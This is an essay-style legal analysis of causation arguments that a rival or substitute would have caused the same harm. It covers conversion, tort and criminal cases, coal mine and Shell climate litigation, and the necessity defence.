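This argument worked at first for the four bombed aircraft. Under the rule then in force, a claim about events abroad had to succeed under both English law and the law of the place where they happened, and Iraqi law required the owner to meet the but-for test for physical loss. Mr Justice Aikens therefore had to decide where the Iraqi government would have put ten airliners if Iraqi Airways had not taken them over. He called this "speculation on a grand scale", according to the High Court's *Kuwait Airways Corp v Iraqi Airways Corp* (2005), a later judgment in the same dispute. Using a diary, letters and witness statements, he concluded that every aircraft would have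 been in the same place anyway.

In *Kuwait Airways Corporation v Iraqi Airways Company (Nos 4 & 5)*, decided in November 2000, the Court of Appeal accepted that finding but held that, under English law, Aikens had been wrong to apply a but-for test to the six surviving aircraft. The owner could recover what Iran had charged for their return, the cost of repairs and of reconstructing the maintenance records, and the cost of substitute aircraft in the meantime.

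The House of Lords affirmed both results. Lord Nicholls explained that when several people in turn wrongfully keep an owner's goods, each deprives the owner of them. If a court applies a but-for test at all, it should compare the owner's actual position with what it would have been if the owner had kept the goods. The likelihood that somebody else would have taken them is no reason to reduce the defendant's liability. On this comparison, Kuwait Airways would probably have recovered for all ten aircraft if only English law had applied.

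Matthew Hoyle (2025), writing in an online discussion among lawyers, imagines stealing a Turner from the Tate and losing it in a fire at home. Under Lord Nicholls's test, a second thief waiting outside the gallery would not change what the first thief owes. A fire at the gallery that would have destroyed the painting should change it, because the gallery would have lost the painting even without a theft. Hoyle thinks parts of the judgment might make the gallery fire irrelevant too, but Lord Nicholls's comparison suggests otherwise.

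It is less clear how much of this applies to negligence, because conversion is a strict tort that protects possession, and a battery company has taken nothing from the tenant. But Lord Nicholls also discussed the but-for test more generally. He gave the example of two people who separately look for a gas leak with lighted candles and cause an explosion. Neither would be liable on a simple but-for test. He thought courts could depart from the test in such cases, and that doing so was a judgment about who should bear responsibility.

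Iraqi Airways' success over the four aircraft did not last. In 2003 Mr Justice David Steel found that two of its managers had lied to the English courts about what the airline did with the aircraft in the first weeks, and had relied on letters they knew were forged. In 2004 Kuwait Airways obtained Iraqi Airways papers from a former employee, who said that Iraqi Airways' in-house lawyer had asked him to hide some of them. LCCSA's *Kuwait Airways Corporation v Iraqi Airways Corporation* (2005) reports that Iraqi Airways had obtained the earlier ruling by fraud.

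Few litigants go that far, but a defendant often controls much of the evidence about what would have happened without its actions. Iraqi law partly addressed this by requiring a taker who knew that the property belonged to someone else to prove that the loss would have happened anyway. If the taker had acted in good faith, the owner had to prove that the loss would not have happened otherwise. Kuwait Airways had conceded the taker's good faith at the first trial, before the fraud came out.

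### Forestalled causes and duplicate causes

Sometimes the other cause really exists. Suppose someone gives a man poison that will kill him in an hour, and ten minutes later someone else strangles him. The strangler caused the death. The poison was a forestalled cause, because the man died before it could work, so the poisoner is guilty of attempted murder at most.

Suppose two fires, each large enough to burn down a house, merge and burn it down together. These are duplicate causes. Either one alone would have destroyed the house at the same moment, so under a literal but-for test neither was a cause. American courts have rejected that result since at least *Kingston v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway* (1927), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court held a railway liable for one of two fires that had merged.

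The rival's unsold battery pack is neither of these. The poison had at least entered the man's body, but the rival's pack was never in the hallway.

Section 26 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts adopts the but-for test. Section 27 adds an exception when multiple acts occur and each alone would have been a factual cause of the harm at the same time without the others. Each act then counts as a cause. The two fires fit § 27, but the battery company and its rival do not, because only one of the two acts occurred. A plaintiff in the tenant's position therefore has to rely on § 26 and a properly constructed counterfactual.

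Many legal philosophers prefer a more general test. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed an early version in 1959, and Richard Wright, an American scholar unconnected with the medical case, developed it in the 1980s. Under this test, a condition is a cause if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set*, meaning that some set of actual conditions was enough to produce the harm but would not have been enough without this one.

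Each of the two fires passes the test. One sufficient set contains the first fire, a wooden house and dry weather. Without the first fire, that set is no longer sufficient, even though the second fire was burning nearby. The poison fails the test because any set in which it kills the man must include his being alive an hour later, and he was not.

The commentary to § 27 gives a harder example, in which three people independently lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain and together push it over. Any two of them could have done it, so no one person was necessary, and none could have done it alone. But each was a necessary part of a pair that could have pushed the car over, so all three caused the loss.

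The word "actual" in this definition is the important one for replaceable defendants, because it means that a sale a rival would have made cannot be in any of the sets. Critics object that the test is partly circular, since we have to know which conditions produce fires before we can say which sets are sufficient. The test can also count very small contributions as causes, such as a bucket of water added to a flood. The tenant has to show that the missing tests belong in the set along with the company's pack, because selling battery packs was not wrong in itself.

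### Burrage and causation in criminal law

The higher standard of proof in criminal cases helps defendants who can point to another cause. The leading American decision is the Supreme Court's *Burrage v. United States* (2014).

Joshua Banka, a long-time drug user, died in April 2010 after a binge that included marijuana, stolen oxycodone, and heroin he had bought from Marcus Burrage. Federal law set a minimum of twenty years in prison for the seller if death "results from" use of the drug. Neither medical expert at the trial could say whether Banka would have lived without the heroin, though one thought his death would have been much less likely. The judge told the jury that the heroin only had to be a contributing cause. The jury convicted Burrage, and he received twenty years.

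The Supreme Court reversed. Justice Scalia wrote that "results from" ordinarily means but-for causation, which the Model Penal Code treats as the minimum for any crime defined by its result. Poison given to a man weakened by several diseases is a cause of his death if he would have lived without it. A baseball team's 1–0 win likewise results from its one home run, but nobody would say that a 5–2 win resulted from an early home run. The government wanted to count any drug that had contributed to a fatal mixture. Scalia replied that Congress could have written the statute that way but had not.

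A civil jury might well have decided causation against Burrage on the same evidence, because it would have needed to find only that Banka would probably have survived without the heroin.

*Burrage* helps a dealer who says another dealer would have made the same sale less than it may seem to. The other possible causes of death were drugs that Banka had taken. The Court asked whether he would have lived without the heroin, and it had no reason to consider whether another dealer would have sold him the same gram. A dealer could try that argument, since the usual formula concerns what would have happened without "the defendant's conduct", but a court would probably reject it because accepting it would remove the penalty wherever heroin was easy to buy. The Court also left open how to treat two causes that would each have been enough to kill, because there was no evidence that the heroin alone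 would have killed Banka.

Weinstein (2019) argues that the decision has done little to narrow the penalty's use. The number of people receiving federal prison sentences under the provision rose by nearly 200% after 2013. This is not conclusive, because prosecutors may also have had more overdose deaths to charge, but it suggests the but-for requirement has not been much of an obstacle.

Burrage also remained guilty of selling heroin. The prosecution did not have to prove that anyone had died from the drug or even used it, so showing that another dealer would have caused the same harm would not have been a defence. Much of the criminal law that applies to companies works the same way. Under § 211.2 of the Model Penal Code, a person commits an offence by recklessly doing something that "may place" another in danger of death or serious injury. In *R v Board of Trustees of the Science Museum*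 (1993), the English Court of Appeal upheld a conviction over bacteria in the museum's cooling towers. The prosecution had to show that the museum had exposed the public to a risk, not that anyone had inhaled the bacteria.

### When the argument works

A defendant has a stronger argument when the victim was already about to suffer harm. In *Dillon v. Twin State Gas & Electric Co.* (1932), a fourteen-year-old boy lost his balance on a bridge in New Hampshire, grabbed an electric company's exposed wire as he fell, and died from the shock. The state's supreme court held that the company's liability depended partly on what the fall would have done to him. If the fall would have killed him, the company had deprived him of only a few moments of life and would owe little beyond compensation for any pain from the shock. If it would have left him disabled, the damages should reflect what he could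 have earned with that disability.

The House of Lords applied similar reasoning to a longer period in *Jobling v. Associated Dairies* (1982). A shop manager hurt his back at work in 1973, which halved his earning capacity. In 1976, before the trial, doctors found an unrelated spinal disease that made him unfit for any work. The employer had to pay for lost earnings only up to 1976.

It matters that the later event in *Jobling* was a disease. In *Baker v. Willoughby* (1970), a driver had injured a man's leg, and a robber later shot him in the same leg, which then had to be amputated. The House of Lords made the driver go on paying for the original disability. The robber would have owed only for the harm done to an already stiff leg, so if the shooting had ended the driver's liability, nobody would have had to compensate the victim for the original disability from then on. The judges in *Jobling*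 criticised the reasoning in *Baker*, and the two cases are not easy to reconcile. But both results fit the general pattern that an illness or accident can reduce what a defendant owes more easily than another person's wrong can.

The argument can also defeat a claim altogether when the defendant supplied something to a wrongdoer. Suppose a shop sells a can of solvent without a required check on the buyer, who uses it to burn down a warehouse. If he already had an identical can in his garage, the shop can plausibly say that he would have used that one. The court has to imagine only a different source for the solvent, because the arson really happened. If the seller of the garage can had done nothing wrong, the shop's sale did not deprive the warehouse owner of a claim against that seller either. A defendant is therefore in a stronger position when the alternative supplier was innocent than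 when it was careless.

A defendant who argues that a wrongdoer would have found the means elsewhere needs evidence about that particular wrongdoer. In 2017 a gunman killed more than twenty people at a church in Sutherland Springs, Texas. He had bought guns from licensed dealers after the US Air Force failed to report a conviction that should have blocked the sales. When families sued in *Holcombe v. United States* (2021), the government argued that he would have found guns some other way. The judge instead found it more likely than not that a proper report would have deterred the attack, and put 60% of the responsibility on the government. Guns are easy to find in Texas, so their general availability was evidently not enough to prove the government's argument. Coal and oil producers make the same argument about the whole market, and AI developers may make it when someone misuses a model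 and similar models were available.

### Two sellers of the same valve

Suppose a factory needs a steam valve at once. Ames and Birch sell the same model from the same foundry at the same price, and neither has tested it. The factory buys from Ames. Six months later the valve bursts and scalds a worker. A proper test would have revealed the fault, and the foundry would have needed a month to correct it.

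Ames admits that it should have tested the valve. It says testing would have left it with nothing to sell for a month, and that the factory would have bought Birch's valve the same afternoon. Suppose the factory's emails prove this.

| Test | Did Ames cause the injury? | Did Birch? |
|---|---|---|
| But-for, read literally | No, because Birch would have supplied the same valve | No, because Birch sold the factory nothing |
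| But-for, leaving out Birch's hypothetical sale | Yes | No |
| Restatement § 27 | Does not apply, because the factory installed only one valve | Does not apply |
| Necessary element of a sufficient set | Yes, if the missing test is part of the set | No, because an unsold valve is not an actual condition |

The first row would leave the worker with no claim against anyone, although two companies had been careless. An English court could avoid this by following *Wright*, since a worker scalded by Birch's valve could have sued Birch. An American court would more likely ask only whether the worker would have been hurt if the valve Ames sold had been sound. Ames should lose under either approach, while Birch, which was just as careless, owes this worker nothing because the factory happened to choose Ames.

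If the factory had fitted both valves to the same boiler and they had burst together, each releasing enough steam to cause the whole injury, both sellers would be liable under § 27 and under the necessary-element test.

If the worker died and the state charged Ames with a crime that includes causing death, the prosecution would have to satisfy the but-for test beyond reasonable doubt. If only one valve burst, the judge would probably tell the jury to consider whether the worker would have lived had it not burst. If two valves burst together, Ames would have a better argument, because *Burrage* did not decide that situation. A charge of selling untested valves would not require an injury, and Birch could face it too if it had sold them to other customers.

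If the worker had an unrelated illness that was going to end her career in two years, *Jobling* would limit her claim for lost earnings to those two years. Ames could not expect the same reduction by showing that Birch's valve would have scalded her in two years' time.

Ames's best defence would be that a proper test would not have found the fault. If the flaw was too small for any available method to detect, Ames would have sold the same valve to the same factory even after testing it properly, and the worker's negligence claim would fail whether or not Birch had a valve to sell.

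## Coal, oil and the claim that rivals would supply the market

For about twenty years, mining companies and governments have argued in court that a power station refused coal from one mine will look for coal from another. Australians call this argument the drug dealer's defence. Its prediction is easier to make than a prediction of what one gunman would have done without a particular gun. Courts have both accepted and rejected the argument, and the result has often depended on the economic evidence.

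The cases in this section concern permits, environmental reviews and a court order about future emissions, not claims for damage already done. A court deciding who should pay for past harm usually ignores wrongs that other people might have committed, but an official deciding on a mine has to compare a future with the mine to a future without it. If a rival would sell more coal without the mine, the official needs to know, because refusing the mine would then achieve less. The rival's sales would also normally be lawful, so there would be no hypothetical wrong to ignore.

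### How much coal a refusal removes

Suppose a government refuses to approve a mine that would have produced 10 million tonnes of coal a year. If rivals replace 80% of it, they sell an extra 8 million tonnes, and the world burns 2 million tonnes less. Economists call this "market substitution". Only perfect substitution, where rivals replace every tonne, would leave the total amount burned unchanged.

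An article in The Conversation explains why other mines are unlikely to fully replace the coal from a mine that does not open. When police arrest a street drug dealer, someone with similar costs takes over the corner, but coal mines have very different costs. If a low-cost mine does not open, the replacement coal tends to come from a mine that needs a higher price to break even, and buyers use less coal when the price is higher.

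The share of lost supply that rivals replace depends on how strongly sellers and buyers respond to the price. Suppose that each 1% rise in price leads other mines to produce 2% more and buyers to use 0.5% less. After a small loss of supply, the price rises until the extra production and the reduced use together make up for the loss. Rivals replace 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5) of it, or 80%. They would replace all of it only if buyers ignored the price, or if rivals could produce as much as anyone wanted without charging more.

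Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has made the worse-replacement argument as well, saying that dirtier resources from other countries would replace Australian ones and raise global emissions. This could be true even if substitution is imperfect, but the replacement coal has to be dirty enough to cancel the saving:

| Share rivals replace | Coal removed by refusing a 10-million-tonne mine | Extra emissions per tonne at which the replacement cancels the saving |
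|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 million tonnes | 100% |
| 80% | 2 million tonnes | 25% |
| 95% | 0.5 million tonnes | About 5% |
| 100% | None | There is no saving to cancel |

These figures are based on the assumption that everyone else's policies stay the same. But one refusal might encourage others, and according to The Conversation's article, most global banks and insurers now avoid new coal projects, which makes it harder for rivals to expand.

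### Predictions without evidence

According to E&E News' *Court spurns BLM's 'irrational' approach to climate review*, the Tenth Circuit's *WildEarth Guardians v. United States Bureau of Land Management* (2017) was the first major federal appeals court decision to deal directly with perfect substitution. The Bureau of Land Management, which leases federal coal, had approved four leases that would extend two surface mines in Wyoming. Together the mines produced about 230 million tons a year, nearly a fifth of American output. The National Environmental Policy Act required the bureau to compare the effects of issuing the leases with those of refusing them. The bureau concluded that carbon dioxide emissions would be about the same either way, because other mines would supply the coal.

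Judge Briscoe found no data behind this conclusion. The bureau had not examined how quickly other mines could expand or how much more their coal would cost, although it admitted that replacement coal would probably be more expensive. It had also relied on a federal energy forecast without mentioning the parts that contradicted its conclusion. In one of the forecast's scenarios for 2030, coal cost 52% more than in the main scenario and Americans used 16% less of it, partly because power companies switched to other fuels. The court held that the bureau's assumption lacked support. It added that the assumption was irrational in any case, because it contradicted basic principles of supply and demand.

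The environmental groups' victory was limited. The court left the leases in place, and mining had already begun under three of them. The bureau had to redo its analysis, but it could then choose the more harmful option if it gave rational reasons. The judges also did not say how much coal a refusal would remove from the market, so an agency with good evidence that rivals would replace 80% of the lost coal might well have won.

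Chief Judge Brian Preston relied on this decision in *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019), in the New South Wales Land and Environment Court. He refused consent for Rocky Hill, an open-cut mine that would have produced 21 million tonnes of coal for steelmaking over 16 years. The company's expert had predicted that if Rocky Hill were refused, investors would develop mines in countries such as India and Indonesia instead.

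Preston replied that the company had no evidence about prices or other possible sources of coal, according to the extracts in *Gloucester Resources case*, an online account of the litigation. He also suggested that developing countries might follow Australia's example and refuse new mines. That was speculative too, but the company had claimed that replacement was certain.

He then reasoned that, whatever the evidence showed, a mine's unacceptable impact doesn't become acceptable because a hypothetical mine somewhere else might have the same impact. This argument is less convincing for carbon dioxide than for most kinds of pollution, because carbon dioxide warms the climate equally wherever it comes from. If rivals would replace every tonne, refusing the mine would do nothing for the climate. A judge might still think that a state should not take part in causing the harm, but that is a different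 reason from preventing it. Preston did not need to settle the point, because he held that the mine's planning, visual and social effects were enough on their own to justify refusing it.

### Two mines in the Galilee Basin

*Gloucester Resources case* lists eight earlier Australian disputes, going back to 2005, in which governments or courts accepted some version of the substitution argument. One concerned the Alpha mine in Queensland, where Hancock Coal planned to extract more than 30 million tonnes a year for at least 30 years.

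The Land Court of Queensland hears objections to mines and makes recommendations to the government. In the Alpha case, it accepted expert evidence that thermal coal, the kind power stations burn, was cheap and easy to obtain. Klapper and Rayner explain in *Court of Appeal dismisses appeal against Alpha coal mine project* that the court found power stations would burn the same amount of coal and produce the same emissions without Alpha. It recommended refusing the mine on other grounds or, alternatively, approving it with conditions. The environment minister approved the mine.

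Coast and Country, a conservation group, took the case to Queensland's Court of Appeal. New Matilda's *Coast And Country Leads Court Challenge To Coal Industry's 'Drug Dealers Defence'* quotes the environmental lawyer Jo-Anne Bragg, who argued that another mine's impact was irrelevant. She said nobody would disregard the pollution from a proposed sewage plant because someone might build an equally dirty one elsewhere. The comparison is inexact because two sewage plants usually pollute different water, while two coal mines add to the same atmosphere.

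The Court of Appeal dismissed the challenge in 2016. It was reviewing whether the decision was lawful, so it asked only whether the evidence supported the Land Court's finding about the coal market, and held that it did. The judges did not rule out a different result on different facts. The Guardian's *Climate change challenge to Gina Rinehart's Alpha mine dismissed by court* (2016) reports that miners could still have trouble under Queensland's environmental law if burning their exported coal made global carbon pollution worse. In 2017 the High Court of Australia refused to hear a further appeal.

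The Climate Litigation Database's *Coast and Country Association of Queensland Inc. v. Smith* describes the practical result as a serious defeat for environmentalists, who could no longer expect Queensland courts to read the environmental statute as requiring them to consider a mine's effect on global emissions. This proved too pessimistic, because in *Waratah Coal Pty Ltd v Youth Verdict Ltd & Ors (No 6)* (2022), President Kingham of the Land Court of Queensland considered the emissions from burning the coal and reached a different finding about another mine in the same basin.

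The parties agreed that burning Waratah's coal would release 1.58 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2029 and 2051. Waratah argued that refusing the mine would not reduce emissions and might increase them because power stations would burn lower-quality coal instead.

Two coal-market experts gave evidence, and neither said substitution would be perfect. Each power station has boilers designed for a particular kind of coal, so it cannot easily switch to another. Waratah's own expert estimated that long-term contracts covered 70% to 85% of coal sales, and agreed that this affected how easily one mine's coal could displace another's. The objectors' expert said that existing producers might cut prices to keep their customers, so a new mine could add to total supply. She also expected demand for coal to fall faster than Waratah's expert did, which would give other producers less reason to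 replace a mine that never opened.

Kingham found that other coal was unlikely to replace all of Waratah's but might replace some. She could not say how much because the experts had not estimated it. An AI developer who said that rivals would soon release the same model would likewise need evidence of how fast they catch up. The lack of an estimate for coal matters less because even a small unreplaced share can be a large amount. If rivals had replaced 95% of Waratah's coal with equally dirty coal, refusing the mine would still have prevented about 79 million tonnes of carbon dioxide.

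Kingham also rejected the claim about dirtier coal. The climate experts agreed that emissions would differ materially only if the alternative was brown coal or something close to it, and Waratah's competitors mostly sold coal of similar quality.

Waratah's argument about substitution was hard to reconcile with its economic case for the mine. Refusing the mine would be pointless only if plenty of other coal was available, but the mine needed strong demand until 2051 to stay profitable and produce its estimated $2.5 billion in economic benefits. On the most generous forecast, buyers in its market would want 512 million tonnes that year, and operating and planned mines could already supply 481 million tonnes of the higher-quality coal. Kingham accepted that supply was no immediate obstacle to substitution, but said that these figures were also a reason to question the public benefit of opening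 another mine. A company that says it is easy to replace will often have this problem, although Queensland would still have collected money from the mine even if the mine's customers did not need it.

She recommended that the government refuse the mine. Her reasons included the likely loss of a nature refuge above it and the effect of climate change on human rights in Queensland, so the substitution finding was only part of the decision.

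### Net increases and small shares

In May 2023 Tanya Plibersek, then Australia's environment minister, had to reconsider the review of plans to extend two coal mines in New South Wales, Narrabri and Mount Pleasant. The Environment Council of Central Queensland wanted the review to cover the effects of climate change on places such as the Great Barrier Reef. Plibersek accepted the climate science but decided that neither extension would be a "substantial cause" of the damage, the test set by the statute.

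According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Environment Council of Central Queensland v Minister for the Environment and Water* (2024), the Minister reasoned that the information did not show that the extensions would cause a net increase in global emissions, which depended on many variables, and that any increase would be very small. Her department estimated that all 534.8 million tonnes of emissions from the Mount Pleasant extension would warm the planet by about 0.00024°C.

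The argument that a contribution is small does not depend on rivals, and defenders of almost any single mine can make it. The department assumed that warming rises in proportion to emissions. On that assumption, a thousand extensions of this size would add about a quarter of a degree, even though the minister could say that no single one was a substantial cause.

The Environment Council lost at trial in 2023 and on appeal in 2024, for different reasons. The trial judge, Justice McElwaine, held that the minister was free to consider what would happen if the mines did not go ahead. *Australian court backs coal mine expansions in key climate case* reports his comment that the case had raised issues for parliament about how to assess global warming risks. Three judges on appeal concluded from the minister's reasons that she had assumed throughout that the mines would go ahead, and had found that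 their contribution was not substantial.

That reading is a little strained, because it is difficult to know whether a mine causes a *net* increase in emissions without asking what would happen if the mine did not operate. But with that reading, the appeal judges did not have to decide whether the statute allowed the minister to use the replacement argument. In *Environment Council of Central Queensland v Minister for the Environment and Water* (2024), the High Court of Australia refused a further appeal, saying that the case was not suitable for settling a question of principle that the lower court had not decided.

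### What *Seven County* changed

U.S. agencies may now have less need for the argument that rivals would supply the market. In May 2025, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. A lower court had overturned the railway's approval, partly because the federal board had not fully examined the effects of more drilling in the basin and more refining elsewhere. The Supreme Court reversed that decision without dissent.

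Justice Kavanaugh wrote that the board did not have to study the effects of separate projects, such as future oil wells and distant refineries, even though the railway might be a but-for cause of the extra drilling. He also told courts to give agencies substantial deference on the scope and detail of their environmental reviews. Even a flawed review does not necessarily require a court to cancel the project.

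The Court did not discuss perfect substitution or overrule *WildEarth*. An agency that makes a claim about the coal market still has to act reasonably and explain itself. But an agency that can leave out the emissions from burning the coal no longer has to argue that they would happen anyway. It is less clear how far this helps the Bureau of Land Management. The bureau controls the coal it leases, so its connection to the coal is closer than a railway's to an oil well, but other companies own the power stations. In 2025 the White House Council on Environmental Quality also withdrew the regulations that the Tenth Circuit applied in *WildEarth*.

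### Shell and fuel from other producers

The environmental group Milieudefensie sued Shell in the Netherlands to make it cut its emissions, including those from customers who burn its fuel, by 45% from their 2019 level by 2030. The Hague District Court ordered the reduction in 2021. Shell had argued that other companies would take its place, but the court said this remained to be seen and that those companies had responsibilities of their own under the Paris climate goals.

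The Hague Court of Appeal overturned the order in November 2024. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the judges agreed Shell was obliged to reduce its emissions but could not determine a precise percentage. They also doubted that a limit on customers' emissions would work. Shell sells a great deal of oil and gas produced by other companies. It could comply by giving up some of that trade, and another trader could then sell the same fuel to the same customers. The court concluded that this would not reduce emissions.

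The replacement argument is stronger for Shell's resale of other companies' oil than for the coal mines. Refusing a mine leaves its coal in the ground, and a rival has to dig up different coal, probably at a higher cost. If Shell stops reselling another company's oil, that company can keep pumping and sell through another trader, whose costs may be much the same as Shell's. Shell's position as a reseller is closer to the street dealer's than to the coal mine's. Milieudefensie relied on research about limiting fossil fuel production, but the order it sought would have let Shell cut its resales instead.

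The finding also concerns only what an order would achieve in future, not whether Shell had contributed to damage from fuel it had already sold.

Milieudefensie appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which heard the case on 22 May 2026. AFP's *Shell clashes with climate activists in Dutch Supreme Court* (2026) reports that Shell still considers a binding target ineffective and counter-productive. Milieudefensie (2026) says a specific percentage has a solid legal basis. According to Chambers' *Climate Change Regulation 2026* (2026), the advocate general should publish an advisory opinion by early 2027, with the judgment following in the second or third quarter of that year.

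The Supreme Court will check whether the appeal judges applied the law correctly and adequately explained their factual findings, but it will not hear new facts. Milieudefensie would therefore still have to overcome the finding that other traders would sell the fuel, even if it persuaded the court that judges can set a percentage.

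## Necessity and why economic need does not satisfy it

The replacement argument does not help the battery company if the charge is only that it sold packs without a legally required overheating test. The company can still plead necessity, also called choice of evils, by arguing that breaking the law prevented something worse, such as its own collapse or a series of fires from the rival's packs.

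Judges accept that a prisoner may run from a burning jail, and that someone lost in the woods may take food from a cabin to survive. Both examples come from *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a decision of the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit. Yet courts have upheld the convictions of unemployed people who took food from a shop, though they may have been just as hungry. A company that pleads financial need has to explain why its case is more like that of the person lost in the woods than that of the unemployed people.

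### What the defendant has to show

American definitions vary, but most draw on six conditions. The examples below come mainly from the treatise section *General Rules* and LawShelf's *Necessity and Duress*, an introduction for students.

- A greater evil avoided: the harm the defendant expected to prevent must be worse than the harm the crime would foreseeably cause. The court makes this comparison, so the defendant's own ranking does not settle it.
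- Imminence: in *Commonwealth v. Leno*, a volunteer gave clean needles to drug users to slow the spread of AIDS. The highest court in Massachusetts refused the defence because the harm was not imminent in any particular exchange.
- No lawful alternative: in *Nelson v. State*, a man whose truck was stuck in a marsh took a Highway Department dump truck to pull it out, and damaged it. He lost partly because strangers had offered to help and he could have called a tow truck.
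- A direct link: the crime itself must be likely to prevent the harm, as leaving a burning jail does.
- No contrary choice by the legislature: a court cannot create an exception that lawmakers have already ruled out.
- No fault in creating the situation: someone who started a forest fire cannot plead necessity for burning down houses to stop it.

A defendant who fails on one condition usually loses the whole defence, and the judge may keep it from the jury, as in *Bailey*.

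If courts apply the rule about fault strictly, a person who carelessly started a forest fire would be legally safer letting a town burn than making a firebreak.

### The Model Penal Code's version

The Model Penal Code avoids this result. Schwartz (2008), in *Is There a Common Law Necessity Defense in Federal Criminal Law?*, quotes § 3.02(1), which applies to conduct that the actor "believes to be necessary to avoid a harm or evil" to anyone. Such conduct is justifiable if:

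- (a) the harm avoided is greater than the harm that the law defining the offence is meant to prevent;
- (b) neither the Code nor other law defining the offence provides exceptions or defences for the specific situation;
- (c) no legislative purpose to exclude the justification otherwise plainly appears.

The Code does not list imminence or the absence of a lawful alternative as separate requirements, but the word "necessary" largely implies both. For example, a crime is not necessary if a phone call would prevent the harm. The Hawaii Legislature's *Choice of evils* copies the section almost word for word but adds that the harm must be "imminent".

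Section 3.02(2) withdraws the defence when the actor was reckless or negligent in creating the emergency or in judging what it required, but only for offences that require no more than that degree of fault.

Suppose a farmer carelessly lets a bonfire spread towards a town, then burns a neighbour's cornfield to stop it. If the state charges the farmer with purposely burning the field, the farmer can still plead necessity, because carelessness would not be enough to prove that crime. If someone asleep in the field dies and the charge is negligent homicide, the farmer loses the defence, because negligence is enough to prove that crime. If the farmer started the bonfire recklessly, the state could also bring a charge of reckless manslaughter. The result would be the same if the farmer's only mistake was failing to notice a wide river between the fire and the town.

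This matters to companies because prosecutors are most likely to allege recklessness or negligence after an unsafe product hurts somebody. An executive who promised shops a delivery date that left no time for testing would have helped create the emergency. An executive who shipped early to keep a rival's dangerous packs off the market, but carelessly overestimated the danger, would lose the defence to a negligence charge.

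The Code has influenced the law of necessity less than its place in textbooks suggests. *General Rules* cites a count of 44 jurisdictions that recognise some version of necessity, many of which leave it to judges. Hoffheimer's *Codifying Necessity* finds that the federal government and most states have refused to enact any version, and calls the Code's wording "bad law almost everywhere". States that did legislate added restrictions. The Maine Legislature's *Competing harms*, for example, covers only "imminent physical harm", so a company there could not use it to defend an offence committed to avoid bankruptcy.

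### England and Canada

English courts usually treat necessity as "duress of circumstances", and Crown Prosecution Service guidance applies the same threshold to it as to duress by threats. In the leading case, *R v Martin* (1989), a disqualified driver took his stepson to work because the stepson was late and might lose his job. The driver's wife had threatened to kill herself if he refused. The Court of Appeal held that a jury should have considered the defence because of the suicide threat. The possible loss of the job would not have been enough.

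English judges have also approved an older, more generous-sounding definition by the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen. It covers acts done to avoid "inevitable and irreparable evil" to the defendant or to people the defendant was bound to protect, if the act went no further than necessary and did no disproportionate harm. The Court of Appeal relied on it in 2000 when it allowed surgeons to separate conjoined twins, knowing that the operation would kill the weaker one. A company would struggle to describe losing a season's orders as irreparable in that sense.

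Canada treats necessity as an excuse. In *R. v. Perka, Nelson, Hines and Johnson* (1984), a ship carrying marijuana from Colombia to Alaska developed mechanical trouble in bad weather and sheltered on the Canadian coast, where it ran aground. The captain feared it would capsize and ordered the crew to unload the cargo. The police charged them with importing it. A jury acquitted them, but the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order for a new trial because the judge had not properly asked the jury to consider whether the defendants had a lawful way out.

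Justice Dickson reasoned that it is unjust to punish people who realistically had no choice. The summary *Perka v The Queen* quotes his description of such conduct as "remorselessly compelled by normal human instincts". Alexi's *the common law defence of necessity* gives the resulting limits: the peril must be clear and imminent, there must be no reasonable legal alternative, and the harm done must be less than the harm avoided.

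A board of directors that discusses a launch over several meetings will struggle to argue that instinct compelled it. Dickson also thought that smuggling did not in itself prevent smugglers from pleading necessity, but that they could not plead it if they should have foreseen that their plans were likely to create an emergency that required breaking the law. That limit would weaken a company's plea too, because competition is among the most foreseeable problems a business has.

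### Hunger and homelessness

Judges have disagreed for centuries about whether starving people may steal. Francis Bacon thought that taking food to satisfy present hunger was not theft. Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century judge, replied that in England it was theft, punishable by death.

Hale's view prevailed in *The Queen v. Dudley and Stephens*, which the High Court of England and Wales decided in 1884. Thomas Dudley, Edwin Stephens, another sailor and a cabin boy, Richard Parker, were adrift in an open boat after losing their yacht in a storm. According to the case note *R v Dudley and Stephens*, they had gone seven days without food and five without water when Dudley and Stephens killed Parker. The three men fed on his body until a ship rescued them four days later. The jury found that the men would probably have died otherwise, and that Parker, who was weaker, would probably have died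 first.

Lord Coleridge, the Lord Chief Justice, held that killing Parker was murder. He argued that the killing was pointless either way, because a ship might have come the next day, making it unnecessary, or might never have come, making it useless. This part of the judgment is weak because it ignores that rescue came late enough for the food to have mattered.

Lord Coleridge's better argument in *R v Dudley and Stephens* (1884) was that if hunger could justify killing, the decision to kill would belong to "him who is to profit by it". He noted that the survivors had chosen the weakest person in the boat. He left mercy to the Crown, which reduced the death sentence to six months in prison.

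The defendants in that case had killed someone, so it could be distinguished from a case about stealing bread. The Washington Supreme Court's *State v. Moe* (1933) concerned only groceries. On 3 September 1932, unemployed people in Anacortes, Washington, marched to ask a relief committee for a larger allowance of flour. The chairman said this was impossible. Between forty and seventy-five of them then went to a shop, where many took food without paying. Two of the defendants forced the manager to unlock the door by threatening violence.

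The defendants offered evidence of poverty in the county, but the trial judge excluded it. The Washington court approved the exclusion, declaring that "Economic necessity has never been accepted as a defense to a criminal charge" and that poverty could count only in mitigation. It upheld three convictions but reversed a fourth because there was no evidence that the man had done more than stand at the scene.

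The court reasoned that such a defence would let individuals take the law into their own hands. But every successful plea of necessity does that, including the hiker's at the cabin. The judges did not go through the separate conditions, and the crowd might have met some of them. Food matters more than a shop's profit on a few bags of groceries, and the marchers had tried a lawful route that afternoon. They would probably have had difficulty showing imminence, because they offered to prove general want in the county, not that a particular person would starve without a particular bag of flour.

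The English Court of Appeal came closer to explaining the distinction in *Southwark London Borough Council v Williams* (1971). Homeless families had moved into a London council's empty houses, and the council sued to remove them. The balance of harms arguably favoured the families, since nobody had been living there, but they lost because their peril was "an obstinate and longstanding state of affairs" rather than an emergency. The court thought that the use of the empty houses should be decided politically.

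Lord Denning accepted that a passenger on a sinking barge may throw another person's casket overboard. He worried that an exception for homelessness would be much wider, because people who were not desperate would imagine or invent a need. Lord Justice Edmund Davies warned that necessity could become "simply a mask for anarchy".

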